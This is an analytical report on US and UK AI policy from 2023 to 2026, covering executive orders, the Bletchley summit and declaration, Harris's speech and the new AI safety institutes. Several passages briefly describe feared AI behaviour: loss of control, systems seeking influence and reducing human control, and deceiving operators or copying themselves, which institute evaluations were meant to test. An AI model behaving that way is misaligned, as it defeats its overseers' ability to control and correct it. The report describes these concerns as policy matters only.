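No model released in 2023 is known to have crossed the general threshold. OpenAI and Google did not publish how much computation they used to train their largest models. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that December. Both estimates are uncertain, but Gemini Ultra would have crossed the threshold only if it used more than about twice the estimated amount.

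Like the July pledges, the order applied to the next generation of models and not to existing ones. With computing power growing about fourfold a year, a model five times larger than GPT-4 was only about 14 months of growth away. The reporting requirement would take effect even before then, because a company had to report its plans before training began.

As methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous ability from a smaller training run, so a fixed threshold based on the number of operations will miss more of the models it was meant to cover. The Commerce Secretary could partly remedy this by revising the thresholds.

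### The rest of the order

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and the frontier provisions take up only a few of them. Safety and security is the first of eight principles. The others concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Biden attached tasks to each:

- Workers. The Labor Department would write principles for employers on limiting harm to staff. Biden wanted workers to have a say through collective bargaining, and opposed AI that worsened jobs or subjected people to undue surveillance.
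- Civil rights. The Attorney General would report on AI in criminal justice, and the housing department would issue guidance on tenant screening. The order names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the steps on which it builds.
- Consumers and patients. Agencies would enforce existing protections against fraud, bias and unsafe products in fields such as health care, finance and education.
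- Privacy. Officials would review the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, and encourage techniques that allow analysis without exposing individuals.
- Government use. Each major agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow common rules on risky uses. Biden also discouraged blanket bans on generative AI in government offices.
- Innovation. The government would make it easier for foreign AI specialists to come and stay, and would support small developers against dominant firms.
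- International work. Diplomats and the Commerce Department would promote common technical standards and responsible practices abroad.

Very little of this concerned frontier AI, the subject Sunak had chosen for the Bletchley summit. The British government had left bias and redress to its existing regulators and kept them mostly separate from the summit. Biden's order covered both biased tenant-screening systems and models that could help build a bioweapon. When Harris argued in London for a wide definition of AI safety, US federal agencies already had deadlines under an order that used one.

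The international section also said that the United States would work with allies on a framework for AI risks while "leading key global conversations and collaborations". The passage does not mention Britain or the summit. This claim to leadership is weak evidence of rivalry, because presidents routinely write that America should lead, but it is in some tension with Biden's remark in June that he was looking to Britain.

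### Months of drafting and a Thursday in the Oval Office

The White House first publicly mentioned an order in July, and months of meetings followed before the text was final. The Associated Press reported on the day of the signing that Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at another two, and that he had questioned technology executives and campaigners at several events. On the Thursday before the signing, he met his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalise the order. According to the AP, they had scheduled 30 minutes but took 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the election of a new Speaker.

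That Thursday was 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society. Sunak spoke in the morning, London time, so American officials could have read the speech before they met, but they could hardly have written 36 pages of instructions to the whole federal government in response to it. The order would probably have looked much the same without a summit, but some observers thought the White House had picked the date, 30 October, to overshadow Bletchley. The G7 also issued a code of conduct for AI developers that day.

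### Sunak's argument of 26 October

Sunak started from a view of the problem that Biden's advisers could have accepted. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that they did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and that they had incentives to build the best models fastest. He concluded that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

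Sunak then declined to legislate. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", as a matter of principle, because the country believed in innovation. He also gave a practical reason when answering questions afterwards. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* quotes him as saying it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it".

The two halves of the speech are consistent if a government has to study models before it can write good laws about them. Britain would build its own team of testers first and decide on rules later. A law drafted in 2023 might have addressed the wrong danger, and the computing threshold shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. Because most of the companies were American, a British law might also have damaged relations with the firms whose cooperation the testers needed.

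A government's limited understanding of AI is a better reason not to restrict what models may do than not to require information about them. Officials do not have to understand a model to make its developer report a training run or hand over test results, and those reports would help them learn what they say they don't know. Biden's order imposed a reporting duty of this kind, and Sunak's speech did not explain why Britain could not do the same. Sunak also said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but without a legal right to see their work, the government depended on the companies to share it voluntarily.

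### Criticism of Britain's course

Business groups had mixed reactions. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed the promise not to rush to regulate, but also urged the government to balance global leadership on frontier AI with "immediate effective governance" and help for firms adopting the technology. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* argued that the prime minister had misjudged what companies wanted. This is plausible, because firms that buy AI tools may value clear rules more than firms that sell the tools.

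Academics were divided. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath told the Science Media Centre that he found Sunak's assurance comforting. Another academic in the same collection of comments thought it was hard to put safety first while promoting tools that nobody had shown to be safe. This academic also disputed that large language models were too expensive for most people, saying that people were already building capable open models fairly cheaply. If that is right, rules for a few rich companies would miss part of the danger, whether or not the rules were binding.

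The left objected that Sunak had omitted worker protection, a subject to which Biden's order devoted a whole section. *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023), in the socialist newspaper Morning Star, reported warnings by unions and experts that his light-touch approach was failing to protect workers.

The Labour opposition wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2024, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said that a Labour government would require companies by law to share their test results, which was close to what Biden had already ordered. Labour included binding regulation in its manifesto for the July 2024 election. The Institute for Government, a think tank, contrasted Sunak's activity abroad on future risks with his light-touch approach at home.

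### American objections

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained that the order would discourage new competitors and expand federal power over innovation. The frontier thresholds can't have been the main reason for the worry about competition, since no start-up in 2023 was likely to train a model using 10^26 operations. The complaint applies better to the many other parts of the order that invited agencies to write guidance and rules. The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence, and a standing duty to report on commercial software stretches that purpose.

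In 2024 the Republican Party made repeal an election promise, describing the order as dangerous and as an obstacle to innovation.

Others thought that Biden had done too little. At the signing he called the order bold but said that Congress still needed to act. Without a statute, the government could demand information about a dangerous model but had no new power to stop its release. The order's survival also depended on who won the next election.

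### Revocation in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's measures at once. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports from developers in September 2024 but had not finished it. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

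NIST had published the two companion documents by its July deadline, so anyone could go on using them. Developers' duty to report, which was the part with legal force, lost its basis. The executive order proved less durable than Britain's policy of voluntary testing, although Sunak's critics had argued that binding rules would be sturdier.

### The American order of June 2026

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws that spring. It reports that an early draft would have made pre-release vetting mandatory, and that a later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The final order made vetting voluntary and cut the government's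 access to 30 days.

The order deals almost entirely with cyber risks. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

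| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's obligation | Compulsory reports | None; participation is voluntary |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Those the NSA's director designates for advanced cyber capabilities |
| What the government receives | Information about training, weights and tests | Access to the model |
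| Timing | Continuing, including plans for training | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Licensing of models | Not in the reporting provisions | The section on access authorises no mandatory licensing |

Biden's order required companies to send reports but did not ask for the model. Trump's 2026 arrangement, which asked for the model but did not require companies to provide it, is closer to the early access that Sunak said he had obtained from three companies in June 2023 than to Biden's order.

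The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, officials defined covered models narrowly or the review was too short. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration was evidently willing to compel a developer in a particular case, though it rejected compulsion as a general rule.

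A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but disclosed none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not check which models the framework covered or what the companies had agreed to.

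On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note, describes it as one page of promises on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, and contrasts the accord's reliance on "self-policing" with the government scrutiny planned in June. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

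In late November 2026, Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules, found several bipartisan proposals in Congress for compulsory audits, incident reports and testing before release, none of which had become law. States have moved faster. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. The outlook in Congress may change, because Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Democratic sponsor was already reworking a frontier AI bill to add audits and wider incident reporting.

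### Britain still has no frontier AI law

Labour won the July 2024 election and announced in that month's King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation for the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament had passed no such law.

The government's explanations have varied. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright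 law is also an odd substitute for safety law, because it covers ownership of the training data and not the dangers of the finished model.

Narayan sounded firmer a few days later. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes him promising to "legislate wherever necessary", and reports that ministers were considering additions to a cybersecurity bill then in the House of Lords, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident.

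In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee praised the UK AISI's research but stressed that the institute was not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagreed about a risk. It listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reports and a power to halt deployment.

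The committee also accepted part of Sunak's argument. American and Chinese firms build most of the strongest models, outside British jurisdiction, so a national law would not be enough on its own. The committee therefore recommended an international convention as well as domestic legislation.

Ministers have moved faster internationally than at home. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. He hopes G20 members will sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

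## Vice President Harris's London speech and the meaning of AI safety

Vice President Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Her sixteen-minute speech to about 250 guests from companies, universities and civil society took the same broad view of AI risk as the order. She argued that "AI safety" should include the harm AI was already doing to ordinary people, whereas the summit's organisers had focused their agenda mainly on dangers that the next generation of models might bring.

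### The speech

Harris told her guests that she would join Sunak's summit the next day and would first speak "more broadly" about American policy. According to the White House transcript, she began with benefits such as new medicines and better harvests, then turned to catastrophic threats, including cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She described them as "without question" profound and said they "demand global action."

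Other threats also demanded action, she went on, because they were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She then asked four questions:

- When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, is that not existential for him?
- When an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, is that not existential for her?
- When biased facial recognition leads to a young father's wrongful imprisonment, is that not existential for his family?
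- When a flood of AI-enabled falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, is that not existential for democracy?

Harris drew her definition of AI safety from these cases. She said AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. Her prepared text read "we must", but she said "I offer that we must", which made it sound more like a proposal.

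Harris called the catastrophic threats profound before she mentioned any others, and she asked for global action on them. People sometimes wrongly remember the speech as a dismissal of catastrophic risk. The Associated Press, in Newsday, accurately paraphrased her as saying that the world should address the full spectrum of risks and "not just existential threats".

A better criticism is that the speech was unbalanced. Harris gave catastrophic threats a few sentences but described four cases of present harm, three of them involving an individual person. Both of her catastrophic examples involved people misusing AI. She gave no example of a system escaping human control, although that was one of the summit's two main subjects and Biden had included it in his order two days earlier.

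She also used "existential" in two senses. In debates about AI, an existential risk usually means one that threatens humanity's survival or permanently ruins its future. Harris extended the word to anything that wrecks one person's life. Her broader usage doesn't show that the two kinds of harm are comparable in scale, but her conclusion doesn't require them to be, since a government can act on both. Her call to address the full spectrum of risks leaves open how to divide limited staff and money between them.

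Harris differed from Sunak more on legislation than on risk. Six days after he declined to rush to regulate, she said history had shown that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers and of democracy. She called the voluntary commitments an initial step and wanted Congress to pass laws swiftly. An Associated Press report carried by PBS described her as urging Britain and other countries to "go further and faster", but in the embassy speech she directed her call for legislation at American lawmakers and did not mention British policy on regulation.

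### The background note

At 13:16, 27 minutes before Harris began, a reporter travelling with her sent colleagues a note from the vice president's office. The note appears in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Journalists could attribute its contents to an unnamed "White House official".

The official wrote that many in the debate wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The United States agreed that those threats were profound, but Harris was "using her time in the United Kingdom to make the case" for dealing with present harms as well. The official added that she often asked, "existential to whom?" Her second aim, the official wrote, was to "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and show that the United States could prompt global action as no other country could.

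The unnamed official's note to reporters is stronger evidence of intent than the speech. It listed the speech's goals, and an unnamed official can be blunter than a vice president, who has to be polite in an ally's capital and whose words can be read in several ways. The two differ most clearly on American leadership. In the speech, Harris said only that American domestic policies should "serve as a model for global policy". She never said that the United States led the world on AI. Yet The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI* reported that she had stressed America's continuing global leadership, which matches the note and not the transcript. Reporters seem to have mistaken the official's explanation for part of the speech.

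The note still has limits as evidence. Harris's own staff had an interest in making her trip look important. The "many voices" could have been American laboratories and researchers as easily as British ministers, and the official did not criticise the summit. It is reasonable to conclude that her office chose London as the place to contest the prevailing idea of AI safety and claim leadership for the United States, but the note doesn't show that anyone wanted the summit to fail.

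British officials had at least a day's public warning of Harris's argument. On 31 October, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) quoted the lines about overriding focus and American leadership. She had already taken this position in May, more than a month before Sunak announced a summit. After meeting the heads of AI companies, she warned that AI could threaten security, infringe civil rights and privacy, and weaken faith in democracy (Harris, 2023, *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*). In July, she discussed AI's risks with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, according to a White House (2023) summary.

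Harris repeated this older argument in London on the summit's first day. Bloomberg reported that she gave the speech away from the conference to get more press attention. Sunak received her at Downing Street that evening and told her the speech had been "incredibly significant".

### What she announced

Besides the American AI safety institute, the White House fact sheet for the trip listed several initiatives:

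- Government use of AI. The White House budget office published draft rules for public comment. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, federal agencies would have to assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal.
- Military AI. In February, the United States had issued a political declaration on using AI responsibly in war, with commitments to legal review, training and rigorous testing. Harris said that 30 countries had now joined it. The fact sheet names 31, including the United Kingdom.
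- Private funding. Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, committed more than $200 million to work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency, and international rules.
- Fraudulent phone calls. The White House would hold an online contest to build tools that detect and block calls using AI-generated voices. The American telecoms regulator recommended working on the problem with Ofcom, its British counterpart.
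- Official and synthetic content. The administration called on all countries to support standards that would let the public identify genuine government material and AI-generated media.
- Rights-respecting government. The State Department planned to draft a pledge on public-sector AI with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries.

The draft rules matched the speech most closely because they gave some protection to people like the man who lost his healthcare plan, at least where the decision was federal.

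Most of the announcements fell outside the summit's subject, so they did not duplicate British work. The military declaration, for example, dealt with armies, while the British organisers were concerned with misuse by non-state actors. Only ten of the 31 countries listed also attended the summit, and neither China nor India was among the ten. Washington was seeking support for a different text from a different group of countries. The announcements could compete with the summit for headlines, but they were not an alternative to it. The $200 million was more than the £100 million Sunak had given his taskforce, but it was private money, and most of its stated purposes had little to do with frontier models.

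### Britain's definition was already broad

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event last updated on 31 October, stated that AI safety had no agreed definition and was best understood as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. Those harms could be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. All four of Harris's cases fit this broad description, so the British government had no narrow definition for her to correct.

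The summit's agenda was much narrower. It concentrated on two categories of risk from frontier AI:

- Misuse, where a model helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technology or interfere with critical systems.
- Loss of control, where an advanced system does not stay aligned with human values and intentions.

The organisers wrote that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation, but they gave several reasons for leaving these mostly to others. The OECD (a group of mainly rich countries), the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe were already working on wider harms, and each country could deal with them at home, as Britain was doing through its March white paper. Frontier risks, they argued, were new and urgent, and no international meeting had yet addressed them. They also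 thought a useful discussion had to be small, with about 100 participants.

A week later, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in preparing the summit, gave MPs a further reason in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. He said even their developers could not predict what such models would be able to do. He added that only governments could test for extreme biological and cyber threats, because private companies lacked the necessary knowledge of them.

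These are decent reasons to keep a two-day meeting narrow, though the one about other forums is the weakest. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at the summit, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. If Kenyan officials wanted to discuss biased algorithms, Britain was referring them mostly to bodies Kenya did not belong to.

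### The paper on frontier risks

On 25 October, the British government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who have worked on catastrophic risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of exaggerated claims about AI. The government said the paper represented neither its policy nor the reviewers' views.

The paper covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control, one more category of risk than the summit's two. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the societal harms included models that contain and magnify biases in their training data. Misuse included dangerous science, cyberattacks and disinformation. In the paper's account of loss of control, people might gradually hand over decisions to misaligned systems, or future systems might actively reduce human control.

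As an example of the first route, Wiggin mentions medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients or recommend the wrong prescriptions, but that people keep using because they often perform at least as well as human decision-makers. This is very close to Harris's example of the man and the faulty healthcare algorithm, but British officials had put it under the heading that sounds most like science fiction. The British paper separated present and future harms less clearly than the public argument about it did.

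### The objections of civil society

Critics in Britain made more radical versions of Harris's complaint. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the campaign group coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. UNI Global Union quotes the signatories as calling the summit a closed-door event, too concerned with "remote" risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now".

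The letter made three complaints. The first was that the agenda was speculative. The second was about the guest list. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said AI was already deciding who was hired and fired while working people were not represented, and the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* objected that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only ones to shape AI's future. The third was about corporate influence, on the theory that companies benefit when governments worry about hypothetical machines instead of existing products.

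*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an academic commentary, linked the first two complaints. Travel costs and British visa delays made it hard for people from poorer countries to take part, and the commentary argued that an agenda centred on catastrophe made this exclusion worse. It attributed the shift towards catastrophic risk partly to the influence of American technology companies.

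British officials answered most of this when MPs questioned them on 8 November. Emran Mian, the civil servant responsible for digital technologies, said people had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones. He said civil society organisations of both kinds had attended and the government had published their names. Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year.

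Clifford also denied that the summit had excluded bias. Asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, he replied, "I think it is a safety risk." For a roundtable on integrating AI into society, the government's researchers had prepared a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class.

Clifford's point about timing is strong on misuse, since a cyberattack using next year's model is not a remote threat. The critics have a stronger case on loss of control. In summaries quoted by CSIS, summit participants described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and agreed that they "do not present an existential risk". The worry was about future models, and nobody could show how likely a loss of control was.

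The guest list is harder to defend. Some civil society groups attended, but Frank reports that most of those in town that week met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park. He thought policymakers underestimated how angry some of these groups were.

The theory of corporate influence is the least convincing, at least in its simple form. If company chiefs suggested the summit, as press reports claim, they helped choose its subject. But that subject was their own products, and in October the British government had asked the companies for more than the White House had. A campaign to distract regulators seems unlikely to have had that result.

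### The Bletchley Declaration, passage by passage

Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the two framings can be tested directly against its text. The table lists passages in the order they appear and notes which government's emphasis each is closer to.

| Passage | What the signatories agreed | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | AI is already used in housing, employment, health, justice and other fields, and poses significant risks there | Harris |
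| Rights and fairness | Human rights, fairness, privacy, bias mitigation and related matters need attention | Harris |
| Deceptive content | The ability to manipulate or generate content may bring unforeseen risks | Harris |
| Frontier models | Misuse and problems of control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Britain |
| Disinformation | Frontier systems may amplify it | Both |
| Cooperation | Countries will work together on a "broad range of risks" and intensify their cooperation on frontier risks | Both |
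| Developers | Companies building frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing | Britain |
| Future work | Countries will build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop policies to address them and support a research network | Britain |

Each of Harris's four cases has a counterpart in the declaration, though a vague one. The signatories mention health, justice, bias, deceptive content and disinformation, call these issues "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. Fortune (2023) described the passage on rights as "broad strokes" that nevertheless acknowledged people's concerns about AI's immediate effects.

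The practical commitments favour the British framing. On human rights, bias and privacy, the signatories welcome other forums' work. They call a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". Their only agenda, which has two points, is for "addressing frontier AI risk", and the research network is also for frontier safety. The UK government got the division of labour it had proposed before the summit, in which the countries recognised the whole range of harms but worked together at Bletchley on a few.

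A supporter of Harris could object that recognizing a problem without a plan to address it commits governments to nothing. That is fair, although the frontier agenda was not binding either, and Clifford told MPs that the Declaration created no formal obligations. A supporter of the British approach could answer that, with China taking part, the countries at Bletchley would have struggled to agree on what counts as bias or how to protect human rights. It was probably easier for them to agree that terrorists should not get help with a bioweapon.

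The discussions were also broader than the agenda. The UK government recorded in the chair's statement after the summit that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but also had a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, attended the summit. She told Data Center Knowledge that ministers seemed to agree that frontier risks were important but that they must also deal with AI's present effects on people's lives. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most advanced systems, spoke of a "surprising consensus" that governments could address both.

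### What the Americans asked for

Harris's speech cannot have shaped the Declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that British officials were circulating a draft dated 16 October and aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. The government announced the finished text before noon on 1 November, nearly two hours before she began to speak. Some of its passages resemble her speech, perhaps because American negotiators asked for them or because other governments wanted the same things.

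The parts of the draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted show how the wording changed:

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" of models | Harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
| "Potentially dangerous" frontier capabilities | "Potentially harmful" AI systems |
| Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
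| AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |

The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but removed every use of "dangerous" and the description of an AI system seeking power for itself. The resulting text is less alarming and closer to Harris's speech, which mentioned bioweapons but not rogue AI systems.

That alone isn't enough to credit the Americans with the milder wording. Chinese, Indian or European officials could have preferred it, or British drafters could have softened the text to get 28 countries to agree. Milligan and Deutsch also quoted only parts of the draft, so their report doesn't show whether the passages on daily life and human rights were there from the start.

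American officials had the chance to ask for changes. Sunak's advisers took the text to the United States, the European Union and China in the weeks before the summit, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Bloomberg reported that the European Commission's requests included a process for international collaboration on frontier safety and an approach that matched the EU's own AI legislation. No comparable account of American requests has come to light. When the committee's chair asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree on, he declined to discuss the content of the negotiations or what any participant had said in closed sessions.

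He named three questions on which countries still disagreed. The first was whether developers should release powerful models openly, and the second was what it meant for the rest of the world that only a handful of companies in the United States, London and China could afford to build them. The third was how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. A week after Harris's speech, Clifford still expected "fierce international debate" about the third question.

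## Two AI safety institutes announced within a week

On 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's speech, the United States announced an AI safety institute. Sunak had announced a British one on 26 October, calling it the world's first, and his government formally launched it on 2 November. The two bodies had similar names but little else in common at the start. The British institute was a working research team with a new name, while the American one was a plan for a new office in an agency that writes measurement standards.

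### From 26 October to 2 November

Sunak announced the institute in a speech at the Royal Society, offering it instead of a law as he declined to rush to regulate AI. According to *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, it would "carefully examine, evaluate, and test new types of AI" for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He argued that Britain was well placed to create it because AI companies had given the country privileged access to their models, which he said no other country had. He also promised to share the institute's work with the world.

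Harris and Raimondo both announced the American institute on 1 November, Harris at the embassy and Raimondo at Bletchley Park. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), Raimondo welcomed the British launch, which was still a day away, and said in the same sentence that the United States "will create its own AI Safety Institute". She also committed to a formal partnership between the two institutes. British officials said Washington had given them notice months before. Sandle and Holton of Reuters reported that Raimondo told the academics and executives in the audience she would almost certainly call on many of them, because "we can't do it alone".

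Britain launched its institute on the summit's last day. Donelan's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented Parliament with a founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, named the US AISI and the government of Singapore as the institute's first two partners. It also quoted Raimondo as saying that the US and British institutes would work "in lockstep", the phrase Biden had used about the two governments in June.

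Neither government wrote its founding text in reply to the speeches of 1 November. The Federal Register office filed NIST's notice inviting organisations to join the American effort, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), at 8:45 that morning in Washington (12:45 in London). The print file of the founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is stamped 13:00 the same day, and Harris began speaking at 13:43.

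The Americans probably had a plan before Sunak's speech of 26 October, though they had time to react to it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a comparative study, dates NIST's web page for the American institute to 26 October. If NIST created the page that day, its staff were working on the institute by the day Sunak spoke. They could have been responding to the speech, but federal agencies seldom move that fast.

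### The British institute

The UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers set up in the spring mainly to build British AI capability and encourage its adoption. In November they split the taskforce, and the institute took over its research team and made its work on safety and evaluations permanent. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department kept the jobs of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. These jobs were closer to the taskforce's original purpose than the safety work, which had developed later.

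The department gave the institute the mission of keeping sudden advances in AI from catching Britain, or humanity as a whole, off guard. The institute would start with three functions:

- evaluating advanced AI systems, by itself and with outside organisations;
- carrying out basic research on AI safety, especially where companies and universities were doing too little;
- passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis.

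The first evaluations would probably cover help with cybercrime, dangerous biology or chemistry, and weapons; effects on society; the strength of a model's safeguards; and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The societal effects the department listed included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy, and Harris had raised similar concerns. The summit's organisers had left most of these effects to other forums, so the institute had a broader remit than the summit.

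The tests were meant to give governments and companies early warning. The department wrote that the institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. It also acknowledged that testers may underestimate what a model can do, since a model may fail a test because the test is poor.

Ministers created the institute inside a department without an Act of Parliament. It was not a regulator and had no legal powers, so its staff could not compel a company to hand over a model. The leading companies had promised the taskforce access to their models, but the department wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. The launch press release carried statements of support from executives at all seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July, but none of the statements mentioned access to models. By October 2024, as Araujo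 and colleagues note, journalists had reported that companies were not always cooperating with the institute's requests, which the institute denied.

The institute did have money, but the initial £100 million was for the whole taskforce, including the functions the department kept, so Sunak overstated the safety funding when he counted all of it. From then on, the institute would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed that much. The founding paper did not state the annual figure. Araujo and colleagues list the budget as £100 million until 2030, which mistakes the initial investment for the total for the decade.

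The researchers also had priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network that was to include two new supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government expected the network to increase Britain's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold.

The AI Safety Institute hired researchers quickly, though at its launch the department had not yet begun to recruit a chief executive. Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, recalled in the institute's fourth progress report (2024) that the department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen, with more than 165 years of experience between them, and was working with 22 partner organisations. In May it had over 30 technical researchers, and Jade Leung, who had joined the previous October, had become chief technology officer.

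### The American institute

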